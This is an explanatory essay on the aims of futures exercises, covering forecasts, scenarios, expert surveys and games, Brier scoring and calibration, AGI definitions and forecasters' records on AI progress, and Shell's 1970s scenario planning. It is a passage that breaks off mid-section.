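# Whether futures exercises should aim at accuracy, shared understanding or action

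## Four things a futures exercise can be for

A futures exercise is any structured attempt to think about what may happen. Governments, companies, climate scientists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers all run them. An exercise may produce a single percentage, a long story or a chart of survey answers, or it may consist of an afternoon of role-play. People use these exercises to make correct predictions, change how participants think, bring a group to agreement, or get an organisation to decide something. An exercise can do well on one of these aims and badly on another, so judging it requires knowing its purpose, which organisers do not always make clear.

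### Forecasts, scenarios, surveys and games

A *forecast* is a statement of how likely something is, precise enough for someone to check later. "AI will change software engineering" is not a forecast, because no outcome would count against it. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a checkable forecast from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of scientists, economists and skilled forecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute polls regularly. In spring 2026, the median expert saw even odds that by 2030 an AI model would succeed on 80 percent of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. METR, the organisation behind the benchmark used in this forecast, publishes its measurements, so anyone can compare the forecast with what happens.

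A *scenario* is a connected story of how events could unfold. The *Annex I Glossary* of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, defines it as a plausible description of the future based on "a coherent and internally consistent set of assumptions", and warns that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". Horizon, one of the oil company Shell's 2026 energy scenarios, assumes that society tries to limit warming to 1.5 °C and describes how it could do so. Some scenarios are meant as predictions, such as AI 2027, an account of very fast AI progress that was offered as a best guess.

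In an *expert survey*, researchers put the same questions to many specialists and report the spread of the answers. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues when AI would gain each of a long list of abilities and how good or bad the consequences would be. In a Delphi survey, the organisers also send the group's answers back to its members and ask again.

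A *tabletop exercise* is a facilitated game in which participants play roles and make decisions inside a scenario. In 2024 the American research organisation RAND ran a series called "Day After Artificial General Intelligence", in which players had to recommend policies for a world where very capable AI had just appeared.

An exercise can combine several of these forms. A game needs a scenario, a survey often collects forecasts, and a scenario writer can attach a probability to the story. Readers therefore cannot infer an exercise's aim from its form.

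### The aims and their beneficiaries

Accuracy matters most to people who have to bet on the future. In 1973 Henry Kissinger, then US Secretary of State, described policymaking as "making complicated bets about the future" and wished for "estimates of the relevant betting odds", according to an article in Lawfare. For this purpose, forecasts should be *calibrated*, meaning that events happen about as often as the forecaster said they would. If she gave a hundred events a 70 percent chance, about seventy should occur. People can use her forecasts without having helped to produce them or knowing how she made them. The drawback is that nobody can score a forecast about 2040 before 2040.

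Some exercises aim to change people's *mental models*, their working pictures of what causes what. Participants gain more than people who only read the report, because they do the thinking. Shell designs its scenarios to "stretch management to consider even events that may only be remotely possible", and an exercise of this kind can succeed even if none of the events in it ever happens. The evidence of success is that participants reason differently afterwards. For example, a manager who took a stable oil price for granted now asks what would disrupt it. But someone can leave a vivid workshop with a new and mistaken idea of how the world works, and a questionnaire that measures only how much people changed their minds would record this as a success.

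Agreement is useful to a group that has to act together, such as a cabinet, a treaty delegation or a company board. Outsiders who depend on the group also benefit if they can now expect it to stick to one position. The organisers can judge success by comparing how far apart the members' views were at the start and at the end of the exercise. This comparison does not show whether the position they converged on is correct.

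A futures exercise that aims at a decision serves the organisation and the people its choices affect. It succeeds when somebody acts differently, for example by reallocating money, preparing a contingency plan or agreeing on a *trigger*, an observable event that will signal when to act or reconsider. The organisation may also work out its *decision threshold*, the probability above which acting is better than waiting. If a precaution costs 1 million and would avert a loss of 20 million, it is worth taking when the loss is more than 5 percent likely. The odds alone do not settle the choice. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that a government official and a venture capitalist may accept identical forecasts and still decide differently, because they weigh security against innovation differently. Success is hard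 to measure by counting new policies, because a well-founded decision to do nothing is also a decision.

### Shared understanding and consensus

"Agreement" covers two conditions, and a group can have either without the other. A group has *consensus* when its members give the same answer. It has *shared understanding* when they work from the same picture of the situation, including a common view of where they disagree.

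Suppose two analysts both put the chance of human-level AI by 2035 at 30 percent. Anna is 90 percent sure that present methods will get there if governments allow it, but thinks there is only a one-in-three chance that governments will. Ben is 90 percent sure that governments will allow it, but thinks present methods have only a one-in-three chance of getting there. Each multiplies 0.9 by a third to get 0.3. If the major governments then credibly announce that they will not intervene, Anna's estimate rises to 90 percent and Ben's only to 33. Their matching forecasts hid a disagreement about whether the main obstacle was governments or present methods.

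Now suppose two colleagues both believe that everything depends on whether investors keep paying for ever larger computers. One expects them to and says 60 percent; the other doubts it and says 20. They disagree, but each can explain the other's number, and both would revise their own in the same direction on the same news. For someone who has to plan, this may well be the more useful pair. Sarma and colleagues take this view, writing that "structured disagreement matters more than consensus", because a decision-maker needs to know whether experts differ over facts, theories or values.

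An average of survey answers meets neither condition. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each respondent's answers and took the mean of the curves, which gives a single date however much the respondents disagree. They also asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would outperform people at every task. About 44 percent answered "not much", 46 percent "a moderate amount" and 10 percent "a lot".

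### What a date for AGI refers to

Much disagreement about advanced AI arises because people use one word for different events. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means, roughly, AI that matches people across most cognitive work. A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach AGI or some other stated level. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and a "fast" takeoff is a short one. Someone can expect AGI to come late and takeoff to be fast. A person who expects AGI in 2040 and a takeoff of a few months thinks the world will have less time to react once human-level systems exist than a person who expects AGI in 2030 and a takeoff of ten years.

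Forecasters define AGI differently. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions in current use. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that can do "most economically valuable work", while other forecasters set the bar at the best human professionals in virtually every cognitive task. The term *transformative AI* refers to AI that causes a change as large as the Industrial Revolution, whatever its abilities. Forecasters may also be predicting different moments: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when people use it widely; or when it begins to affect productivity, jobs or security. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. The lag may be much shorter for AI because companies can distribute software almost at once. Even so, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and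 an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

Grace and colleagues ran their survey in autumn 2023 and published the journal version in 2025. They asked 1,714 respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and 774 about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do the same for every occupation. In both cases they told people to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The respondents' combined forecasts gave an even chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

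An occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation, yet the forecast dates for the two are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect a framing effect and mention several possible causes. Only the question about tasks came with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The people asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, which may have made full automation seem harder. They may also have read the question as being about adoption. That mistake is easy to make, since even Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment, which respondents were told to leave out. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, an analysis on the survey team's site,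 AI Impacts, recommends combining the two sets of answers, though its author is only moderately confident that this is an improvement.

The format of the question also changes the forecast date. Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities. For the task version of the question, the fixed-probability group put an even chance 17 years ahead, and the fixed-year group put it 34 years ahead. The researchers could not tell which format gives more accurate answers, so they weighted the two equally to get the 2047 date quoted in news stories.

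Newer figures should be read with the same care. In the spring 2026 poll of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, AGI meant a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Experts forecast whether and when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does, a 50 percent chance of happening by 2050. The second figure is a *conditional forecast*, a probability that holds only if a stated event occurs. The overall chance reaches 50 percent only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). That happens between 2050 and 2065, the year by which the experts put the conditional chance at 75 percent.

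The choice of respondents also matters. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, covers a survey in which half the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI describes them, admitting that this oversimplifies, as junior AI professionals who expect such machine intelligence by 2040 and think it might go horribly wrong.

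Some people say AGI has already arrived. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". The AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, objected in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. The journalist George Musser observed in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that AI met some older definitions several years ago but still lacks faculties that others treat as essential. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities and expects it in two to three years, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Shane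 Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him, avoids the dispute over definitions by using two terms. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he expects "minimal AGI", which handles the cognitive tasks that most people can do, to precede "full AGI", which covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, by three to six years.

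Sarma and colleagues report that in RAND's 2024 games, players' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had. Better definitions would not remove all the disagreement, because people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

### Two traditions

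People in the forecasting tradition treat uncertainty about the future as something they can measure and learn to reduce. They turn a vague worry into a question with a closing date and a rule for deciding the answer, collect probabilities from many people, and score them once the outcome is known. Metaculus, a website where thousands of people post and update their probabilities, works this way. One common measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not; lower is better. Much of the research concerns the forecasters themselves. *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, by fp21, a group that wants to reform American foreign policy, describes a search for the personalities, skills and techniques that lead to greater accuracy, and reports that training improves forecasters.

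Scenario planners make no predictions, so they offer nothing to score. According to Tetlock and Scoblic's (2021) *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, they believe so many futures are possible that one can speak only of their plausibility. Herman Kahn of RAND pioneered the method in American military planning, and companies adopted it as an alternative to basing every plan on one official view of the future. Planners typically write two to four stories that differ on the points they find most uncertain, then ask how a strategy would fare in each and which early signs would show that events were heading that way. They still have to judge likelihood, if only roughly, because they must choose the few stories that deserve a manager's time from countless possible ones.

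In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), Peter Scoblic and the psychologist Philip Tetlock noted that people often see scenario planning and forecasting as standing "at philosophical loggerheads", and argued for combining them. RAND and Metaculus have since tried to do so in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, which sets out a five-step method. Experts and stakeholders map the forces that could shape an issue, as scenario planners do, and forecasters then concentrate on those that are both important and uncertain.

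## Aiming at accuracy: how forecasts and scenarios are scored

Few people scored political experts' predictions until Tetlock began collecting them. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going and what would come next, which made it hard to say what an "expert" was. Tetlock compared experts' forecasts with events for about two decades, and reported in 2005 that the average expert struggled to beat simple rules such as assuming that nothing would change.

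### Calibration and the Brier score

Suppose Clara and David answer the same ten yes-or-no questions, and five of them come out yes. Clara says 50 percent every time. David says 80 percent for five questions, four of which come out yes, and 20 percent for the other five, one of which comes out yes. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. Clara scores 0.5² = 0.25 on every question. David scores 0.2² = 0.04 on the eight questions where he leaned the right way and 0.8² = 0.64 on the two where he leaned the wrong way. His average is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16, which is better than Clara's 0.25.

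| Forecaster | Stated probability | Questions | Came out yes | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 50% | 10 | 5 | 0.25 |
| David | 80% | 5 | 4 | 0.16 |
| David | 20% | 5 | 1 | 0.16 |
| David, if bolder | 95% | 5 | 4 | 0.18 |
| David, if bolder | 5% | 5 | 1 | 0.18 |

Clara and David are both perfectly calibrated, since events happened exactly as often as each of them said. But Clara's forecasts are useless because she gives the same probability for every question, while David can tell likely events from unlikely ones. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to measure calibration and this ability separately. The average Brier score equals the uncertainty of the questions, minus a term for how well the forecaster tells likely events from unlikely ones, plus the calibration error. Half the events happened, so the uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Events happened 80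 percent of the time in one of David's groups and 20 percent in the other, each 30 points from the overall rate, which lowers his score by 0.3² = 0.09. If he had said 95 and 5 percent instead, he would have separated the questions equally well, but each probability would have missed the true frequency by 15 points, adding 0.15² = 0.0225 to his score.

Ten questions are too few to expose that overconfidence reliably. If David's original probabilities are right and the questions are independent, the bolder David gets the better score whenever nine or ten questions turn out the way he thinks more likely, which happens 38 percent of the time. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Someone who forecasts rain in the Sahara will score better than an equally skilled person who forecasts rain in London.

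For this reason the Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for difficulty on ForecastBench, its ongoing comparison of AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports a score of 0.117 for an Anthropic model released in October 2024 and 0.102 for an xAI model tested a year later. The superforecasters are another 0.017 ahead. Good forecasters' scores differ by a few hundredths of a point, and it takes a great many questions to tell such a difference from luck.

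### Why the Brier score favours honest answers

A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by stating exactly what they believe. The Brier score has this property. Let *p* be the probability that a forecaster believes and *q* the probability she states. With chance *p* the event happens and she pays (1 − *q*)². With chance 1 − *p* it does not happen and she pays *q*². Her expected penalty is

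*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term does not depend on what she says. She controls only (*q* − *p*)², which falls to its minimum of zero when she states her real belief. If she believes 70 percent and says 70 percent, her expected penalty is 0.21. Saying 90 percent raises it to 0.25, and claiming certainty raises it to 0.30.

Without the squaring, the score would no longer reward honest forecasts. Suppose the penalty were simply the gap between the probability and the outcome. A forecaster who believes an event is 70 percent likely would then expect a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 if she said so, but only 0.30 if she said 100 percent. Anyone who thought an event more likely than not would do best by claiming to be certain, and readers could not tell a hunch from a near-certainty.

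Under a proper scoring rule, honesty is guaranteed to be the best strategy only for forecasters who want the best expected score. In a contest with one large prize, a competitor may do better to exaggerate and hope for a lucky run, since second place wins nothing. The rule also does little to encourage honesty in forecasters who care more about influencing readers than about their score.

### Scoring a story

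Scenarios are harder to score because a story makes many claims at once. If a scenario has ten independent steps, each 80 percent likely, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 percent. So a writer who chooses the more likely outcome at every step can still end up with a story that is probably false. For even odds that the whole story is right, each step would have to be more than 93 percent likely. Each added detail lowers the odds further, but tends to make the story seem more likely to readers. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often rate a detailed event as more likely than a vaguer event that includes it.

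The steps of a real scenario usually depend on one another, which can greatly change the scenario's overall probability. For example, AI progress might have a 75 percent chance of staying fast, with each of ten steps 95 percent likely if it does and 35 percent likely if it does not. Each step is then 80 percent likely overall, because 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.8. The whole scenario has a 45 percent chance, compared with 11 percent if the steps were independent, because they tend to succeed or fail together. Multiplying the separate probabilities without considering what the steps have in common therefore underestimates the chance of a coherent scenario.

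A judge could treat the scenario as one claim, true only if everything in it happens. A story with nine correct steps out of ten would then count as false, just like a story with none. A good score would also be easy to get. A writer who honestly gives her ten-step story an 11 percent chance scores about 0.01 when it fails, which is close to perfect, but a writer who gives an absurd story the same chance gets the same score.

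Scoring the scenario as ten separate questions works better. If the writer gives each step 80 percent and eight happen, her average Brier score is 0.16. If only four happen, it is 0.40, which is worse than the 0.25 she would get by saying 50 percent throughout. The scores therefore distinguish a good scenario from a bad one even when neither comes true in full. However, an event that happens a month after the deadline counts the same as one that never happens, so question writers often ask about several deadlines.

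The separate scores also leave out the links between the steps, which are often the reason for writing a story. A scenario may assert that a government will restrict AI exports *because* a rival has stolen a model. A judge can test part of this claim with a conditional forecast of how likely restrictions are if a theft happens, but can score it only if the theft occurs. Even then, an accurate forecast may not show that one event caused the other. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) illustrates this with an election. A bad economy may put a party in power, so forecasters can correctly expect its victory and a bad economy to go together although the party did no harm. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying this problem with the strategy game Freeciv because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes, which they cannot do in the real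 world.

Whoever draws up the list also has to choose the questions and decide how much each one counts. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, put progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, but at 75 percent when it averaged the 15 predictions individually, seven of which concerned computing power. Many writers attach no probabilities to their predictions. The annual State of AI Report marks its past predictions as hits, partial hits or misses, so an unlikely prediction that comes true earns the same mark as a likely one. It marked as "partial" a prediction that the European Union would soften the early implementation of its AI law.

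### What the tournaments established

The strongest evidence that some people are reliably better forecasters comes from a contest that ran from 2011 to 2015. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, invited teams of researchers to submit probabilities for hundreds of geopolitical questions, such as whether a leader would lose office by a certain date. It scored the forecasts with the Brier rule. The Good Judgment Project, a team led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and won the contest.

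The project assigned volunteers at random to different working conditions to find out what improved accuracy. A short training course in probabilistic reasoning did, and so did working in teams. The project also combined individual forecasts, giving more weight to people with better records, and pushed the combined figure away from 50 percent, reasoning that each person held only part of the available evidence. Tetlock and his collaborators called the most accurate 2 percent "superforecasters", according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Their scores did not fall back towards the average the following year, as they would have if these people had merely been lucky. Most of the questions closed within about a year, so the contest showed skill at that range but did not test longer ones.

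Later evidence supports the finding that groups can be well calibrated. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) summarises an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four platforms, with horizons from hours to years. Overall, events happened about as often as the platforms' probabilities implied, but in some highly consequential areas the forecasts were consistently too high or too low. Such errors can offset each other across areas, so a good overall record is weak evidence about any single field, including AI.

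AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, though the comparison relied on extrapolating from superforecasts last collected in 2024. A contest with fresh human forecasts gave a similar result. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on the site's own scale, far too little to rule out chance. The margin had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

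According to Alexander, this success has not carried over to questions about AI itself, where the best people and programs have underestimated progress every year.

### How forecasters have done on AI

Around the end of 2024, the AI 2025 survey collected predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people. Epoch AI compared the median answers with what happened. Two of the starting scores jumped when OpenAI announced its o3 model soon after the survey opened.

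| Question | Starting point | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55%; 72% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2%; 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
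| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on two benchmarks, overshot on one and undershot on two. Their revenue forecast was about half the true figure, only partly because the starting figure was out of date. That figure, $4.7 billion, dated from August 2024, and by December the companies' revenue was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives $19.2 billion, far short of the true total. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had better data to extrapolate for benchmarks than for effects on the wider world.

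Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The medians were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models acting autonomously and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The medians' Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, which average 0.26, slightly worse than the score for answering 50 percent each time. Three ratings by one company are weak evidence of anyone's forecasting skill. Nobody could score the fourth question, on persuasion, because OpenAI removed that category from its framework during the year.

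The Forecasting Research Institute asks similar questions over longer periods through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. Members of the public answer the same questions. LEAP's early results lean the same way. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey in which panellists forecast the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, compared with 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model.

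Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a wider set of forecasts with events up to October 2026. Todd sits on the panel and was more optimistic about AI than most of its members, but he still expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. It reached 94 percent in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the total passed $100 billion in July. According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

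Todd's tally probably exaggerates how often forecasts were too low. Some of the forecasts run to the end of 2026 or later, and when the number being forecast is rising, scoring before the deadline can show that a forecast was too low but not that it was too high. The misses also share a cause. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 forecasters did not know whether the faster trend would last, so one wrong belief about it could produce a dozen wrong answers. But early scoring does not explain a benchmark that in 2026 is already within three points of its 2030 forecast, and the evidence that forecasts were too low is strong for FrontierMath and revenue.

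Not all forecasts of AI have been too cautious. The AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades public claims, had settled five by September 2026 and found that four had failed, including predictions that by the end of 2025 AI would be smarter than any human and would write 90 percent of code. The site selects the most prominent claims, which are likely to be the boldest. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked an earlier survey of 352 AI researchers against events six years later and judged their answers on 32 milestones to be about right overall. Forecasters have underestimated AI mainly in the recent period and on measures of what it can do and earn.

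### How wording decides a score

A LEAP question about mathematics shows how far a good score can be from good foresight. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. The panel forecast whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve another. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave this a 10 percent chance by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040.

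Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, based his forecast for the end of 2027 on the rules for when a Millennium Prize problem counts as solved. The Clay institute decides, and it waits at least two years after a solution is published. A solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027, so Mayland gave a 2 percent chance that a problem would count as solved by then. He expected the Forecasting Research Institute's scoring to reward him for this. For 2030, where the rule matters less, he gave 40 percent, twice the panel's median.

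In September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. The Clay institute cannot recognise the solution before late 2028, so the answer for 2027 will still be no. Mayland's 2 percent will score a nearly perfect 0.0004, and the median expert's 10 percent will score 0.01. Someone who had foreseen the breakthrough but overlooked the recognition rule and said 90 percent would score 0.81. Todd calls his own estimate of 7 percent by the end of 2027 "woefully off", although it would score very well under LEAP's wording. Forecasters who read the rules carefully deserve credit for answering the question they were asked, but someone who wants to know how fast AI is improving at mathematics would learn more from a question with a different closing rule.

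Readers can also mistake what a figure measures. LEAP's first report gave 23 percent for a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. In the discussion below *Introducing LEAP (2025)*, a critic pointed out that panellists had predicted what share of the panel would later say this scenario best matched events, not how likely the scenario was. Similarly, a candidate whom pollsters expect to win 55 percent of the vote does not have a 55 percent chance of winning. The Forecasting Research Institute changed its wording.

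### AGI forecasts and the case for milestones

Nobody has yet scored a forecast of AGI against an outcome. Metaculus has two long-running questions, both still open, on when the first "weakly general" and the first "general" AI system will appear. Their median answers have stood at September 2027 and November 2030. Sarma and colleagues add that most past predictions of AI timelines were informal and had vague targets. They cite an analysis of 95 such predictions in which those of experts looked no different from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed.

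A forecaster's record on other subjects is an uncertain guide to their accuracy on long-range questions. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere (2023) gives reasons why the skill may not transfer. People improve by predicting, checking and correcting themselves, which they cannot do often with questions that take ten years to close. They may also pick up habits that hurt them at longer range, since "Things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for the next three months but could be a bad one for the next 15 years. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI researchers know the subject and superforecasters know how to forecast, but no evidence shows how to weight the two groups on AGI. The best test so far was discouraging, since participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers had almost no correlation with their views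 on long-term risks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

The obvious way to test long-range forecasts early is to score intermediate milestones. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 should expect certain things to happen by 2027, and someone who expects it in 2060 should expect fewer of them. Judges could score those nearer claims first and give more weight to the people who did better.

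This works only if the rival views disagree about the milestone. Suppose a reader gives equal credence to a short-timelines view and a long-timelines view. If a milestone has a 70 percent chance on the short view and a 60 percent chance on the long view, seeing it happen raises her credence in the short view from 50 percent to only 54 percent (0.7 / 1.3). If it had a 10 percent chance on the long view, the same event would raise her credence to 88 percent (0.7 / 0.8). Even an impressive milestone is weak evidence for either view if both camps expected it.

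Accuracy on the AI 2025 survey's milestones did not distinguish people who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 from people who expected it later. The first group made more aggressive benchmark forecasts, but the two groups scored about equally well, with a slight and statistically insignificant edge for the later group. Part of the reason is that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise rapidly and still expect AGI to be far off. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, who argues that AGI is decades away. A crucial disagreement between them is over how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards AGI, which the scores themselves cannot settle.

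The measures also become less useful as models improve. When researchers introduced MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, in 2020, the leading model scored about 43 percent. Three years later GPT-4 scored 86 percent, close to human experts, and the test could barely distinguish the best models. Some of that gain may come from memorization. GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option 57 percent of the time, which suggests that it had seen test questions in training. Even a sound measure may be hard to interpret. As Sarma and colleagues observe, a system that beats people in 80 percent of fields may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the remaining 20 percent involves.

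Better milestones would test points on which the camps' predictions differ. Sarma and colleagues suggest tracking whether models can handle unfamiliar tasks, how deeply businesses build AI into their work, and what share of AI research AI performs. The last measure bears most directly on takeoff, but outsiders can barely observe it because AI companies hold the data. Asking the people involved is a poor substitute for that data. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster.

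Milestones have been most useful for exposing views that treated what then happened as too unlikely. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a major unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium problem, and their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have done it in less than two years, and by October 2026 it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The view of AI progress behind the 2054 answer needs revision, at least for mathematics. How much the result should change anyone's forecast of when AGI will arrive is less clear. Many of the LEAP panellists who were optimistic about the mathematics question argued that mathematics suits AI because people can verify the answers. Much of the work that AGI would have to do cannot be checked this way.

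## Aiming to change how people think

Forecasters learn from their scores that they were wrong, but only after the event. Scenario planners care less about the number a manager forecasts than about the mental model behind it, which they try to change while there is still time to act on a better one.

### How an exercise is meant to work

Planners usually begin by finding out what the participants take for granted. For example, the managers of a hospital that wants to build a surgical ward might all say in interviews that they expect more patients because the population is ageing. They might also all assume that patients will stay overnight after an operation. They don't defend this second assumption, because they aren't aware of making it.

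The planners then write stories that explain how such an assumption could fail. In one, a shortage of nurses leads hospitals to send patients home the same day, and insurers see how much this saves and stop paying for nights on a ward. Managers could dismiss a low estimate of bed use on its own as pessimism, but to reject this story they have to say which step is wrong, and so have to think about what keeps patients in beds.

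Next, the managers spend several hours imagining themselves in the story. It is eight years later, half the ward is empty, and they must decide what to do with it. By working out the consequences themselves, they discover which of their other plans depended on full beds. Companies that leave scenario work to consultants may miss this stage. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) raises this concern about the climate scenarios that large Australian companies publish.

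Finally, the planners look for changes in what the participants notice and consider. The hospital's finance director might start asking how many operations still require an overnight stay, or want a building that the hospital could later convert into clinics, even if she still thinks the ward will fill up.

An exercise can go wrong early if the planners share the managers' blind spots. *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention* (Balarezo and Nielsen, 2017), a review of 137 articles, found that writers on the method pay little attention to bias in the first search for information, when people tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. It also cites studies that found many scenarios unimaginative and preoccupied with current issues.

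### Pierre Wack and the oil shock

Shell made the method famous. Pierre Wack, who led its scenario work for much of the 1970s, was an economist and former magazine editor interested in Eastern philosophy, according to Harvard Business Review (2013). In *Scenarios*, the first of two articles about the work, Wack (1985) recalls that Shell's planners used to look six years ahead and assume that existing trends would continue. Oil had long been plentiful, which gave buyers more bargaining power. But when some of the planners looked further, first to the year 2000 and then 15 years ahead, they came to expect that demand would use up the spare capacity and leave the world dependent on the Persian Gulf, whose governments would limit production to make their one valuable resource last.

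In 1971 Shell began to experiment with scenarios, and Wack's team wrote four. In one, current trends continued. In the other three, respectively, producing countries tripled their tax on oil, economic growth halved, and coal and nuclear power took a larger share of the market. Top managers saw nothing in the scenarios to act on. Wack concluded that his team had listed uncertainties the managers already knew about without giving the managers a way to judge between them.

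The team then studied what each producing country would want. The oil companies' reasoning implied that Saudi Arabia would be pumping 20 million barrels a day by 1985. Its government would then earn more than it could usefully spend, and inflation would erode the surplus, so it would do better to leave oil in the ground. Iran could spend the money, but the team expected its reserves to start shrinking within about five years, which gave it a reason to raise prices instead of output. No country had both ample oil and a pressing need for more revenue.

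In September 1972 Wack presented six new scenarios in two families. The A family began with a break in oil supply in 1975, when the producers' Teheran price agreement would come up for renegotiation. Private companies might solve the problem, governments might step in, or the problem might go unsolved and lead to an energy crisis.

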